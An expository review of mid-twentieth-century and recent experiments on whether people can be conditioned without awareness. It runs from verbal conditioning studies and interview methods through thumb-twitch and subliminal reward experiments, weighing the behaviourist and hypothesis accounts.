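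An interview can also miss knowledge that participants certainly have. In *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning* (Richman, Riddle and colleagues, 1970), 80 students at the University of Cincinnati did a version of Taffel's task. While waiting, each student chatted with someone who was secretly working for the experimenters. This person made only small talk with half of the students. The other half also heard that this person had just finished the experiment, and that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "we". These students plainly took in the hint, because they used the two pronouns much more than the others did even before the experimenter began to say "good".

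Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which students had been told about the contingency asked them all questions published by Spielberger's group. Eleven of the 40 who had been told did not report the contingency, compared with 14 of the 40 who had not been told. If the interview identified the same proportion of those who knew in both groups, about 36 of the students who had not been told must have known the contingency, including ten of the 14 who seemed unaware.

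That estimate is probably too high. The person in the waiting room had finished by saying, "Better not say I told you about it", so the told students had a reason to keep quiet that the others lacked. The experimenter had also stopped saying "good" for the last 30 sentences, which gave everyone time to forget. In a similar experiment by Levy three years earlier, told students reported the contingency more often than untold ones. Still, a published interview failed to identify more than a quarter of the students who had been told the contingency an hour or less before.

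Richman and colleagues did not side entirely with either view. They thought the students chose what to say and were not responding automatically to reinforcement. But a cooperative student will both use the pronouns the experimenter wants and answer the interviewer's questions fully, while an uncooperative one will do neither. Awareness would then seem necessary for conditioning even if both depended on cooperation.

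Researchers can sometimes check interview answers against other evidence, such as response times. In the mid-1950s Charles Eriksen and James Kuethe went through a list of words several times, asking people for the first word that came to mind in response to each. They gave a shock after certain answers and again whenever a person repeated one of them. Bulgarella reports that people who scored low on awareness in an intensive interview dropped the shocked answers as fast as those who scored high. Only the high scorers became slower to respond to the words that had prompted those answers, and they said they had been holding back one answer while looking for another.

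The difference in speed suggests that the interview separated people who were doing different things. This is some of the best evidence that consequences can change what people say without a deliberate strategy. The consequences were painful shocks, though, and avoiding an answer that hurts may be easier to learn without thinking than giving one that pleases.

### Knowing the rule and knowing the reason

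In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people give one that anyone in their culture would find plausible. These reasons are often correct, but an observer could have given the same ones.

In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, which was closer to verbal conditioning, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name a detergent. The pairs made them more likely to say "Tide",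 but they explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

These findings make it much less surprising that none of Hildum and Brown's participants thought the interviewer's "good" had influenced their answers. Such a denial is nearly worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to dismiss all reports of awareness. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about what they are attending to, what they have noticed and what they plan to do. An experimenter can check a participant's report that the interviewer said "good" after the participant said "we", but the participant may be no better placed than anyone else to judge whether the "good" caused him to say "we".

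Dulany's interviews asked for both kinds of report. His reinforcement hypothesis concerns events that a person could observe. But his theory gives the most important role to an intention, and the person's report cannot establish that this intention *caused* the response.

### What an awareness test has to do

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) reviewed the evidence for many kinds of unconscious learning, including conditioning, and proposed two criteria for a test of awareness. Under the information criterion, the test must measure the knowledge that produced the change in behaviour. Under the sensitivity criterion, it must be able to detect all of the person's relevant conscious knowledge.

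Greenspoon's questions may have asked about the wrong thing, because he was listening for plural nouns while his students may have been following a series. Levin's first four questions missed some of what participants knew, since 16 people had more to say when questioned further. Shanks and St. John found no area in which anyone had satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They also argued that people who can't state a rule have often learned particular examples or fragments. A speaker who remembers only that the experimenter murmured after "forks" and "plates" can consciously use those examples to get more murmurs, but will answer "no" to a question about a principle.

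An experimenter might meet the second criterion by showing people pairs of words and asking which word in each pair would have drawn a murmur. This would pick up partial knowledge that an interview misses. But someone might choose correctly because one word just felt better, without knowing why, and the experimenter would count them as aware. A test strict enough to satisfy a sceptic may therefore be unable to detect unconscious learning.

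Weak tests of awareness have remained common. In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (2016), Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, in which people get faster at finding a target among other shapes when the same layouts recur. Researchers usually call this learning unconscious because people do no better than chance when asked to recognise the layouts. But when Vadillo and his colleagues pooled the recognition tests, people scored about 0.3 standard deviations above chance. A test with 20 participants would miss an effect that small about three-quarters of the time, and researchers would then report that nobody was aware.

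A non-significant result does not show that awareness or learning was absent, so it can also mislead critics of unconscious learning. Levin's 41 unaware people did not gain significantly more than the controls, but a group of that size could have been too small to reveal a small gain.

Sorting people by their awareness after the session adds a further error, which Shanks described in *Regressive research* (2017). Suppose 100 people all know a contingency equally well and take a test on which guessing would earn 50 points. Their average is 60, but luck gives individual scores a standard deviation of 10, so about 16 people will score 50 or less. An experimenter who classes these 16 as unaware will find that they learned as much as everyone else, and may conclude that awareness makes no difference. On a second test their scores would rise towards 60, an effect known as regression to the mean.

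Greenspoon left out the ten students he classed as aware, but this kind of selection can miss aware people and count them as unaware. A longer interview reduces the error but does not remove it, since some people will always have a bad memory or a reason to keep quiet. An experimenter can avoid the problem by deciding at random, before the session begins, who will know the contingency.

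## Experiments that changed what participants knew or wanted

When an experimenter randomly chooses which participants to tell about the contingency, the two groups should be equally attentive and cooperative at the start. Any difference in their later speech, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the information. The experimenter also knows that the knowledge came before the change in speech.

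If people say more plural nouns after hearing the rule, then knowing the rule is enough to change what they say, but this kind of experiment doesn't show whether the murmur also works on people who don't know it. To test that, an experimenter has to keep people from learning the rule while continuing to reinforce them.

### Telling people the rule

Weinstein and Lawson used Greenspoon's procedure and reinforced plural nouns, but varied how much they told people about the experiment. Maxwell gives the results:

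| What the experimenters told people | Use of plural nouns |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a correct response | No significant difference from people who heard no murmur |
| That there was some kind of correct response | Increased |
| The correct response, halfway through the session | Increased far more than in any other group |

The large increase in the last group is the least informative result, because participants who had just been told that plural nouns were correct could produce them whether or not the experimenter murmured.

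The people who knew only that a correct response existed still had to work out from the murmur which response it was. They heard the same sound after the same kind of word as the people who knew nothing, but only they changed their responses. The murmur seems to have worked when people had a reason to treat it as a clue. The hypothesis account predicts this result, which is hard to explain by automatic strengthening because that should have affected both groups.

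A behaviourist could reply that the murmur wasn't a reinforcer until the instructions made it one. But then its effect depends on what people believe about it, as in Mandler and Kaplan's results.

Knowing the rule in advance makes less difference when the rule is easy to discover. The students who got the hint from Richman and colleagues' confederate in the waiting room used the pronouns more than the others at first. But once the experimenter began saying "good", the two groups no longer differed in how often they used the pronouns or how fast their use rose. They also didn't differ after the experimenter stopped saying "good".

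The students who had been told nothing may have worked out the rule within a few sentences and caught up, as Salzinger thought people usually did with these cards. Or hearing "good" may have led them to use the pronouns more often without their knowing it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the experimenters informed one group but did nothing to keep the other from working out the rule.

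An experiment by Moss in 1963 went against the hypothesis account. Dixon reports that Moss gave people instructions designed to make them either more or less ready to become aware. The instructions changed their awareness scores but not how much they conditioned. If awareness caused conditioning, raising awareness should have increased conditioning. But the instructions may have changed only what people were willing to report, in which case the groups were equally aware and should have conditioned equally well.

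### Keeping people too busy to guess

In a 1965 experiment, Paul Dixon and William Oakes tried to prevent people from forming hypotheses. 100 psychology students made up sentences from cards like Taffel's, with a ten-second pause between cards. During that pause, some of the students had to do a complicated colour-naming task meant to leave them no time to think about what had earned the last "good".

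The students who named colours learned about as well as those who didn't. Among the students with free pauses, those with a better idea of when the experimenter said "good" showed more conditioning. But among those who named colours, Dixon found no significant relationship between conditioning and any of the three steps in Dulany's theory. So the task seemed to have removed the relationship between what students knew and how much they learned.

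This was a serious problem for the hypothesis account. If people change their responses only because they have worked out what the experimenter wants, a task that keeps them from working it out should also prevent the change.

The critics' best answer was that the colour-namers had been aware after all. Wong, Harrison and Stopper (1966), in *Intertrial activity, awareness, and verbal conditioning of children*, used a similar task with 75 fifth-grade children. The experimenter said "good" when a child began a sentence with "they", and some of the children named the colours of poker chips between sentences. Some children appeared to have learned without awareness when it was assessed with questions like those of Dixon and Oakes, but when the researchers used a more detailed and specific question, conditioning occurred only with awareness.

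A specific question can reveal the answer, particularly to a child. But, as with Levin's longer interview, that doesn't easily explain why awareness and conditioning were correlated.

Ten seconds of colour-naming also seems unlikely to keep anyone from noticing such a simple rule. A student who says "I went home" and immediately hears "good" may guess the rule before the colours appear. Naming the colours could then make the student forget the guess before the interview, or describe it badly. That would explain why the students who named colours still learned, and why their interview answers didn't predict how much they learned.

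Dixon thought that a distracting task leads people to form irrelevant guesses, for example that the experiment is about colours. Such guesses would confuse an interview. But to show that people can learn without knowing the rule, Dixon and Oakes needed evidence that the colour-namers didn't know it at the time, and they had only the answers people gave afterwards.

### Wanting to hear "good"

People who know the contingency equally well don't all change their responses by the same amount. Some of the difference depends on the task. Simkins found in 1963 that equally aware people conditioned better when the reinforced words were "long" than when they were "medium" or "short". Charles Spielberger suspected that much of the remaining difference depended on whether people wanted the reinforcer, and tested this in two experiments that Maxwell summarises.

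In the first, published in 1962, Spielberger, Levin and Shepard gave 45 women a sentence task like Taffel's. They tried to vary awareness through the instructions, which encouraged a third of the women to become aware, discouraged another third and were neutral for the rest. However, more women became aware with the neutral instructions than with either of the others. The encouraging instructions did make the women who became aware under them especially keen to hear "good", and these women changed the most. The unaware women showed no sign of learning.

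In the second experiment, published in 1963, Spielberger, Berger and Howard said "good" when 61 male students began sentences with "I" or "we". Again only the aware students learned, and those who said they had wanted the reinforcer learned more than those who said they hadn't.

Both experiments used interviews after the session to measure how much people had wanted to hear "good", so people may have inferred their wishes from what they had just done. The first experiment is a little stronger on this point because its instructions, given before the task, seem to have affected motivation.

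Even if the results are right, a behaviourist would also have predicted that "good" wouldn't reinforce a student who doesn't want it, just as food doesn't reinforce a pigeon that has just eaten. The two accounts differ about people who want the reinforcer but don't know how to get it. These people should still learn if reinforcement strengthens responses automatically, but they can't if learning depends on acting on a hypothesis about what earns the reinforcer. Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys's hot-chamber experiment supports the hypothesis account, because nearly everyone wanted the cool air but only those who knew how to get it learned.

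Knowledge can also reduce the reinforced behaviour if people dislike what it implies about them. In 1963 Paul Ekman, Leonard Krasner and Leonard Ullmann asked people to say what came to mind about ambiguous pictures, in a setting that resembled psychotherapy. They used the instructions to vary how much people knew and how people regarded the task, because they thought this was better than asking about awareness afterwards. According to Maxwell, they reinforced remarks about "personal problems" in some people and "empathic" remarks in others.

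Making people more aware of the contingency led them to hold back the reinforced remarks if they associated those remarks with something unpleasant. There was some evidence that people whose instructions gave them a favourable view of the task took the interviewer's responses as approval and made more of the remarks that earned it. Whether a person could state the contingency therefore poorly predicted whether they would be conditioned.

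This is hard to explain if awareness is merely a by-product of conditioning, since strongly conditioned people should not have become less likely to make the remark when they knew more. The result fits Dulany's theory, in which knowledge affects behaviour only through what people decide to do. The speaker who objected to being led into talking about family had done much the same thing.

How people feel about the experimenter may matter too. In another experiment by Krasner and colleagues, which Dixon describes, the experimenter murmured and nodded when people used emotional words in their stories. This had less effect when earlier dealings between the experimenter and the participant had been hostile. Awareness did not make a significant difference.

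### Do people who need approval condition more?

If people change because they want to please, those who most want approval should change most. In 1961 Douglas Crowne and Bonnie Strickland tested this with Greenspoon's task and a questionnaire on the need for social approval. Participants reported whether they had admirable but unlikely qualities, such as never resenting being asked to return a favour. Those who claimed many of these qualities probably cared a good deal about making a good impression. High scorers changed their use of plural nouns more than low scorers did.

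Later results did not support this. Spielberger, Berger and Howard used the same questionnaire and found that students' scores were unrelated to how much they wanted to hear "good" or how much they changed. Rosenthal and colleagues also found that women with a high need for approval were no more likely to change.

The difference between the tasks may be responsible. In Greenspoon's task, a murmur is the only sign of what the experimenter likes, and someone anxious for approval may listen for it more carefully. The rule in Taffel's card task is so obvious that even an indifferent student will almost certainly notice it. This is a guess, and none of these experiments compared the two tasks directly.

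The questionnaire may also fail to measure the relevant wish. A person may want to hear "good" because it means they are solving a puzzle, and care little what the experimenter thinks of them. Another may badly want to be liked but see no reason to think saying "we" will help.

### Doing what the experiment seems to want

In *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, Page (1969) tried to separate knowing a contingency from knowing what the experimenter hopes to find. The 288 students followed a procedure much like that of the earlier experiments on pleasant and unpleasant words, but with nonsense syllables on a screen. Pleasant spoken words always followed one syllable, and unpleasant words always followed another.

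The students then rated the syllables from pleasant to unpleasant. Each student's score was the difference between the two ratings, which could range from −6 to 6, with positive scores in the direction expected from conditioning. They also answered a long questionnaire about what they had noticed and when.

| What students said they knew before rating the syllables | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not the pairing | −0.02 |
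| The pairing, but not which ratings the experimenter expected | 0.11 |
| The pairing and the expected ratings | 4.6 |

Students gave the ratings the experimenter expected only if they had worked out what those ratings were. Seven students had worked this out but said they had resisted, and they showed no conditioning. In an earlier study by Page, a woman whose husband was called Bill explained that she didn't dislike the name, but "for purposes of this experiment, I marked Bill bad".

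The averages in the table depend on what students remembered knowing, and only 18 students knew the pairing without knowing the expected ratings. An earlier study by Insko and Oakes found that knowing the expected ratings had no effect beyond that of knowing the pairing.

Page also ran a comparison that didn't depend on the students' memories, varying how many other syllables were mixed in with the two important ones. Every student saw each important syllable 18 times, but some saw two other syllables and others saw ten. The average score was 1.77 with two extra syllables and 0.66 with ten. Page had expected this because the extra syllables made the pairing harder to notice. But they could also have interfered with automatic learning, so this result alone doesn't show whether the effect depended on noticing the pairing.

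The other comparison was between students tested in the first two weeks of the semester and students tested 11 weeks later, after most of an introductory psychology course. The later group averaged a score of 1.80, compared with 0.94 for the earlier group. The course shouldn't make feelings about nonsense syllables easier to condition, but it might well help students guess the purpose of the experiment. In the later group, 134 of the 144 students knew what conditioning meant, compared with 69 of the 144 tested earlier.

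The woman who marked Bill bad knew what answer was wanted and gave it for that reason, though she didn't believe it. She is about as clear a case of a yes-man as these experiments offer. But some of the others who went along may not have been trying to please. Page thought that some students took the ratings as a test of whether they had noticed the pairing, and gave the "right" answer to show that they were clever.

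There is fairly good evidence that participants must want something for conditioning to work, at least among those who know the contingency. The evidence that they must want to please someone is much weaker, and the most direct test, the questionnaire on need for approval, gave mixed results. The answers alone don't show whether a person agreed to please someone or to win points in a puzzle.

### Rewarding the rule and the action separately

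Verplanck reasoned from behaviourism that if stating a hypothesis is just another kind of verbal behaviour, an experimenter should be able to reinforce it separately from the action it is supposed to guide. In his card-sorting experiment with Oskamp, some students heard "Right" for stating the correct rule and others for putting the card in the correct pile. The rules students stated and the way they sorted the cards seemed to diverge.

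Verplanck used 110 picture cards, and the correct rule was to put single objects on the right and groups of two or more on the left. Once a student had been correct ten times in a row, the experimenter began saying "Wrong" after four in every ten correct responses as well as after all incorrect ones. A third group, which sorted cards without stating any rule, put 71% in the correct pile, almost exactly the same as students who stated rules but heard "Right" for their placements.

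Dulany and O'Connell reanalysed the experiment in 1963, and Dixon says the separation between rule and action turned out to be a statistical artefact. The table shows how much of that separation guessing can explain, assuming students follow any workable rule they state and otherwise have an even chance of choosing the correct pile. It includes results from Mark Rilling, who later repeated part of the experiment.

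| Students | Stated a workable rule | Predicted correct placements | Actual correct placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for placements | 48% | 74% | 72% |
| Rewarded for placements (Rilling) | 57% | 79% | 73% |
| Rewarded for rules | 94% | 97% | 77% |

The students rewarded for placements did no better than they could have by following their rules and making some lucky guesses, so their results show no sign of learning beyond those rules. The students rewarded for rules sorted about 20 points worse than they would have by following the rules they stated, and guessing doesn't explain that gap.

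One likely reason is that "Right" was a poor guide to where a card belonged. These students heard it after 59% of their correct placements and 44% of their incorrect ones. Some cards may also have been ambiguous, since a horse and rider could count as one principal object or two.

A later experiment is harder to explain. Verplanck first rewarded each student for stating four different rules, one after another, and then for placing cards by a fifth rule that the student had not mentioned. The students eventually put every card in the correct pile, though this could take several hundred trials. Many never stated the fifth rule and kept stating rules much like the original four.

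Students could not have sorted every card correctly by guessing, but they could have remembered where many of the cards went, because they saw the same 110 cards repeatedly over several hundred trials. They may also have been using a rule that they didn't state. When Verplanck questioned students in these experiments, they often mentioned rules that they hadn't said aloud. They had some reason to keep repeating the old rules, since they had earned "Right" for them.

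Punishing people for stating rules can have a similar effect. In Zlotowski's (1958) *Hypothesis Behavior and an Attempt to Extinguish It in a Learning Situation*, students learned to sort cards by one rule, spent up to 30 trials hearing "Wrong" after every rule they stated, and then learned to sort by another rule. To finish each problem, they had to place 12 cards in a row correctly. After these trials, significantly fewer of those who solved the problem could say what the rule was. They may have lost confidence in their rules or just become tired of being wrong. In either case, people can fail to report a rule because of how others responded to their earlier guesses.

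Approval can also make people confident in a rule that doesn't exist. In another of Verplanck's experiments, students had to find the rule that made some pictures a "plus" and others a "minus", but there was no rule. From the eighth picture until at least the thirtieth, they heard "Right" whatever they wrote down. All 25 ended up certain or very sure of at least one rule. Those who followed the instruction to mark their growing confidence typically thought they knew the rule after four "Rights" in a row, and were certain after five more.

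Verplanck took this to mean that reinforcement strengthens unspoken hypotheses as well as spoken ones. That may be true, but the students were also reasoning quite well, except that they trusted the experimenter. Someone guessing between plus and minus would be right nine times in a row only about once in 512 attempts, so nine "Rights" are good evidence for almost any rule that predicted them.

### Brewer's argument and the behaviourist reply

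William Brewer, then a young assistant professor, wrote to everyone in the University of Illinois psychology department that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans (Brewer, 1972, *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*). He enclosed a draft of the paper he published in 1974 and asked for references for or against his claim. He argued that the results of conditioning experiments made sense only if people came to expect certain events and acted on those expectations. He also thought the department should shift its teaching and money accordingly, and later recalled that the letter made his tenure decision very close.

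Brewer's claim covered both classical and operant conditioning. He drew on interviews, but much of his case came from experiments that separate what people know from what they have experienced. An experimenter can tell people about a contingency before they encounter it, or tell them that it has ended, and see whether their responses change at once. An experimenter can also hide the contingency behind another task and see whether people still learn. If responses change with the information and don't appear when people fail to notice the contingency, automatic strengthening seems to explain little.

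Philip Hineline and Barbara Wanchisen replied in 1989 that people's hypotheses might accompany conditioning without contributing to it, like the rat's slightly early lever presses. When people do act on a hypothesis, Hineline says, behaviourists call this rule-governed behaviour, meaning behaviour controlled by instructions, including those people give themselves. Behaviourists had studied this too, and believed that people learn to follow rules through reinforcement.

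The first part of the reply, that beliefs merely accompany learning, doesn't fit Weinstein and Lawson's results, because changing beliefs should then have made no difference. Everyone who was reinforced heard the murmur after plural nouns, but what they said still depended on what the experimenters had told them. Ekman's experiment is also hard to reconcile with this view, because greater awareness could shift behaviour in the opposite direction to the one reinforced.

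The second part is more plausible, but accepting it means conceding a lot. If speakers say plural nouns because they have told themselves to, the murmur has not directly strengthened that response, even if years of reinforcement taught them to follow instructions. The remaining disagreement is about where rules and the habit of following them come from, which experiments with murmurs and pronouns could not settle.

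Hineline and Wanchisen more reasonably objected that Brewer accepted very vague links between what people said and what they did. They also objected that he hadn't explained what consciousness is or how an expectation turns into an action. Dulany had at least proposed an answer to the second question, with measurable steps from a hypothesis to an intention.

Hineline also finds it ironic that cognitive psychologists soon accepted unconscious memories and attitudes after arguing so hard against unconscious conditioning. His point is partly fair, but unconscious memory doesn't imply unconscious conditioning. A person may have a memory they can't report and still need to notice which responses the experimenter follows with "good" before they give more of them.

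Brewer's claim is also so sweeping that a single convincing exception would defeat it. The colour-naming experiment is not convincing enough, given what Wong and colleagues found with a better question. Bulgarella reported that people classed as unaware learned about as well as those classed as aware, and that both did better than a control group, but this again depends on whether the interview classified people correctly. Experiments on muscle twitches too small to feel are a more serious challenge, because people can hardly decide to make a movement they don't know they are making.

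## Experiments in which the response or cue could not be noticed

Conditioning experiments usually give less predictable results with people than with animals, and psychologists have often put this down to what people tell themselves to do. In *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959) tried to avoid this problem by using a twitch of the left thumb too small to see, which people did not notice and so couldn't tell themselves to make.

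### A twitch that switched off a noise

Each person sat in a reclining chair and listened to music through earphones, with electrodes on the left hand. The equipment amplified the thumb muscle's electrical activity a million times and displayed it on a meter. The experimenter watched the meter for a few minutes and picked out a small needle swing, representing one to three millionths of a volt, that appeared no more than once every minute or two.

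After measuring the baseline rate for ten minutes, the experimenter added a loud hum to the music. Whenever the chosen swing appeared on the meter, the experimenter pressed a key that turned off the hum for 15 seconds, or postponed its return by 15 seconds if it was already off. This continued for an hour, with a short break in the middle. A person who twitched at least every 15 seconds could keep the hum off completely.

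The 12 people with usable results formed four groups of three, and each group knew a different amount.

| What the group knew | Twitches during conditioning |
|---|---|
| Only that the study was about noise and body tension | Increased in all three people |
| That some tiny response controlled the noise | Increased in all three |
| That the response was a tiny twitch of the left thumb | Increased in one of three |
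| The same, and they could watch a meter for the first half-hour | Increased in all three, who earned the most quiet |

In interviews afterwards, people in the first group still believed they had no control over the noise and seemed astounded to learn otherwise. Two people in the second group said they had soon given up looking for the response. The third claimed to have discovered that it was a routine of subtle rowing movements with both hands, tiny wriggles of the ankles, a slight shift of the jaw to the left, a breath out, and then waiting. This routine may well have included a thumb twitch, which would make the claim a correlated hypothesis.

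The third group is the hardest for the hypothesis account to explain. Two of its members knew what to do, wanted the quiet and tried hard, but they kept making deliberate twitches that were too large to count, which left little opportunity for the small ones. The one who succeeded had misunderstood the instructions and spent the time slowly pressing an imaginary button. In Dulany's theory, a response changes because the person intends to make it, but here the intention interfered with the response, and people without it did better.

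However, the experiment was very small. Hefferline and colleagues started with 24 people, but lost 12 of the records to equipment failures, electrical interference and fidgeting. They gave no rule for deciding when a record had too much interference, and the person choosing which needle swings to reward knew what the experiment was meant to show.

They also had no group for whom the hum came and went regardless of their twitches. A loud hum might make people tense, and tense muscles might twitch more, so without a comparison like Hoover and Deitchman's, the rise in twitching is weaker evidence of conditioning.

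Laurenti-Lions and four colleagues repeated the experiment in 1985. Hineline reports that they improved the design, used computer-based equipment, and got similar results. Their participants were even less able to say that the experiment had anything to do with their hands. Because a computer can apply the same standard to every twitch, the result is harder to blame on someone misreading a meter.

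In 1963, Hefferline and Perera tested whether a twitch could also work as a cue. Whenever a person's left thumb twitched slightly, the experimenters played a tone. The person earned money by pressing a key with the right hand within two seconds of the tone. The experimenters then gradually turned the tone down to nothing. People kept pressing the key after twitches, remarking only that the tone was getting hard to hear. When the experimenters brought the tone back, slightly after each twitch, people said they heard two tones in quick succession.

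Hineline suggests that reinforcement had created a new perception. If so, the twitch itself had come to sound like a tone. But these people knew what earned the money as well as anyone could expect, since they thought they had to press when they heard a tone and pressed when they seemed to hear one. They were unaware of the twitch but aware of the rule they were following.

### The double agent

In their 1969 study, Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer did not hide the response, but gave the participant a reason to watch somebody else's behaviour. They told the participant, who was conducting an interview, that he was the experimenter and that his job was to reinforce a particular movement by the interviewee. The interviewee was the real experimenter, and used that same movement to reinforce one of two verbal prompts that the participant gave. Rosenfeld and Baer called the procedure the "double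 agent" because each person was trying to condition the other, but only the interviewee knew it.

The interviewee reversed the relative rates of the two prompts seven times. Rosenfeld and Baer questioned the interviewer frequently throughout. He was not aware that his own speech was changing, and he had irrelevant theories about why he had more success with the interviewee at some times than at others.

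Demand characteristics can't easily explain this result. As far as the interviewer knew, the experiment was about the other person's movements, so he could not have chosen his prompts to please someone who was studying them. He also had no reason to keep quiet if he noticed the rule, because a prompt that brought on the movement was what he was looking for.

The interviewer apparently learned to bring about the movement he wanted, whereas the people in the hot chamber wanted cool air but never worked out how to get it.

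His theories may have been more relevant than they looked. Suppose he believed that the interviewee moved more when he sounded interested, and one prompt made him sound more interested than the other. He would have used that prompt more, and it would have worked. But he would have had to drop the theory when the interviewee began to reinforce the other prompt, take it up again later, and still not mention the prompts when questioned.

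If each reversal had been as likely to fail as to succeed, the chance of seven successes in a row would be 1 in 128. The chance would be higher if the interviewee could wait for the prompts to shift before starting the next reversal, since two rates that vary at random will eventually cross. Even so, repeated reversals in one person are better evidence of conditioning than a single rise, which might come from practice or boredom.

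A single case like this could refute Brewer's claim, but it can't show how often people learn this way. Rosenfeld and Baer did not find the effect in everyone. They thought it might depend on the setting and on how a person normally used the words in question, and concluded only that verbal conditioning without awareness can occur in some people. In 1970 they published a version with an automated double agent, which could not reveal anything through an unplanned look or change of tone.

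The direction of influence was also unexpected, because the person influenced was the interviewer, who was in the therapist's position. A client who brightens after certain remarks may be conditioning the therapist to make more of them, and recordings like Truax's would look much the same.

### Rewards signalled by unseen symbols

Behaviour analysts still cite the thumb experiment. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a blog post on the website of their international association, ABAI, points out that even cognitive psychologists now accept that much behaviour has causes outside awareness. This does not show that rewards can teach people what to do without their awareness, and the best-known modern evidence that they can has held up badly.

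In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008), twenty adults played a game for money in a brain scanner. On each trial, an unfamiliar symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled images, called masks, that kept people from seeing it. The player then chose between a safe response, which earned nothing, and a risky one. The risky response won £1 with one symbol, lost £1 with another, and neither won nor lost money with a third. For some players the risky response was to press a button, and for others it was not to press it.

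The players knew that the outcome depended on a hidden symbol, and the experimenters encouraged them to follow their intuition. Each player did three sessions of 120 trials, with new symbols in each session. Someone choosing at random would have broken even on average, but these players won about £7.50. That works out as taking the risk on about 24 of every 40 winning trials and 17 of every 40 losing ones. When they finally saw the symbols, they preferred the winning ones to the losing ones.

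Pessiglione and colleagues described the learning with a standard formula from machine learning, called Q-learning. Each symbol has a value, which changes after every risky choice:

New value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

With a learning rate of 0.2, a symbol's value starts at zero and rises to 0.20 after one £1 win and to 0.36 after a second. The higher the value, the more likely the player is to take the risk. The formula doesn't require the player to state which symbol wins, so it is close to a mathematical version of automatic strengthening. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, rose and fell with the values and errors that the formula predicted.

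To check that the symbols were invisible, the experimenters flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked whether they looked the same or different. They chose this test because a player who couldn't recognise a whole symbol might still learn consciously from part of the flicker. Over 120 trials, players were right 48% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The experimenters excluded two other people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had beaten chance on the test and won unusually large amounts.

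Those two people suggest that a glimpse of the symbols can be worth a lot of money. The visibility test could have missed players with a slighter glimpse, since someone able to tell the symbols apart 55% of the time would still have been classed as unable to do so about four times in five. The group averaged 48%, so it is unlikely that there were many such players. Players who did better on the test tended to win a little more (a correlation of 0.26), but with 20 people that could easily be chance.

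### Later attempts to repeat the result

Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people learned from masked symbols, but only when they attended to the place where the symbol appeared. Most researchers who have since checked more strictly whether people could see the symbols have found no such learning.

Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, gave 29 people a similar game with pictures of objects, adding random speckle to make the pictures harder to see. The pictures had four levels of difficulty, from clear to almost invisible, and people later tried to identify them at each level. The researchers fitted a line relating how well people identified the pictures to how well they had learned from them. They used this line to estimate learning for someone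 who could only guess at the pictures, and found no evidence that such a person would learn.

Reber and colleagues raised the stakes from €0.20 to €1 a trial as the pictures became harder to see, so the players had little reason to give up on the hardest ones. The method should also have favoured a positive result, because errors in measuring visibility tend to flatten the line, which makes learning from unseen pictures look greater than it is.

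Lina Skora has been the most persistent critic of the 2008 finding. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments. The first followed the 2008 game, with changes to make it more sensitive. The second replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself, as food is, and shortened the delay between symbol and reward. It also hid the symbols differently, using continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep a person from seeing what is shown to the other. In both experiments, the data favoured the conclusion that people had learned nothing, which is a stronger result than failing to find learning.

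Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, also undertook a registered replication of the 2008 experiment, committing to a plan in advance. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome, published in 2023, as a failure on its page for the experiment, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

A later experiment, reported by Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024) in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, checked visibility on every trial instead of once at the end. Each game used one symmetrical and one asymmetrical symbol. After every choice, people said whether the symbol had been symmetrical and whether they had any confidence in that answer, even a hunch. The researchers discarded each trial on which someone was both correct and confident. Of the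 38 participants, they also excluded 12 who had seen too many of the symbols and one who seemed not to be paying attention when the symbols were in plain view.

A learning score of zero meant that people responded the same way to the winning and losing symbols. The remaining 25 people averaged 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. The masked result was about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if they had learned roughly as much as people do from barely visible symbols.

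The experiment can't rule out a very small effect. The conclusion would also have held if tested against a score of 0.7, which the researchers had estimated from the 2008 experiment, but the data would have been inconclusive against scores below about 0.3. A score of 0.3 could mean pressing the button for 56% of the winning symbols and 44% of the losing ones. Over a few dozen trials, neither the player nor an onlooker would be likely to notice such a small difference.

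Unlike the earlier experimenters, Skora and colleagues let people learn the visible symbols almost perfectly, then masked the same symbols and asked them to carry on. Performance fell to chance. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) trained habits in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*. Seventy-five people learned over 400 trials to take or pass up ice creams that went with four symbols, and then some of the ice creams changed in value. People slipped back into their old responses when they could see the symbols, but when the symbols were masked they responded at chance and showed no leaning towards the habit.

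*Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports a similar gap in a bodily reaction. People's hearts slowed markedly after a mistake when they could see the symbols, but not when they couldn't.

The tests with familiar symbols limit what we can conclude from the failures to learn. If a masked symbol can't prompt a response that someone already knows well, it isn't surprising that rewards can't attach a new response to it. The mask may stop the symbol from reaching the parts of the brain that choose what to do, in which case people couldn't learn to respond to it through either automatic strengthening or a hypothesis. A behaviourist could accept all these results and still hold that rewards strengthen responses to things people see clearly but have never connected with the reward.

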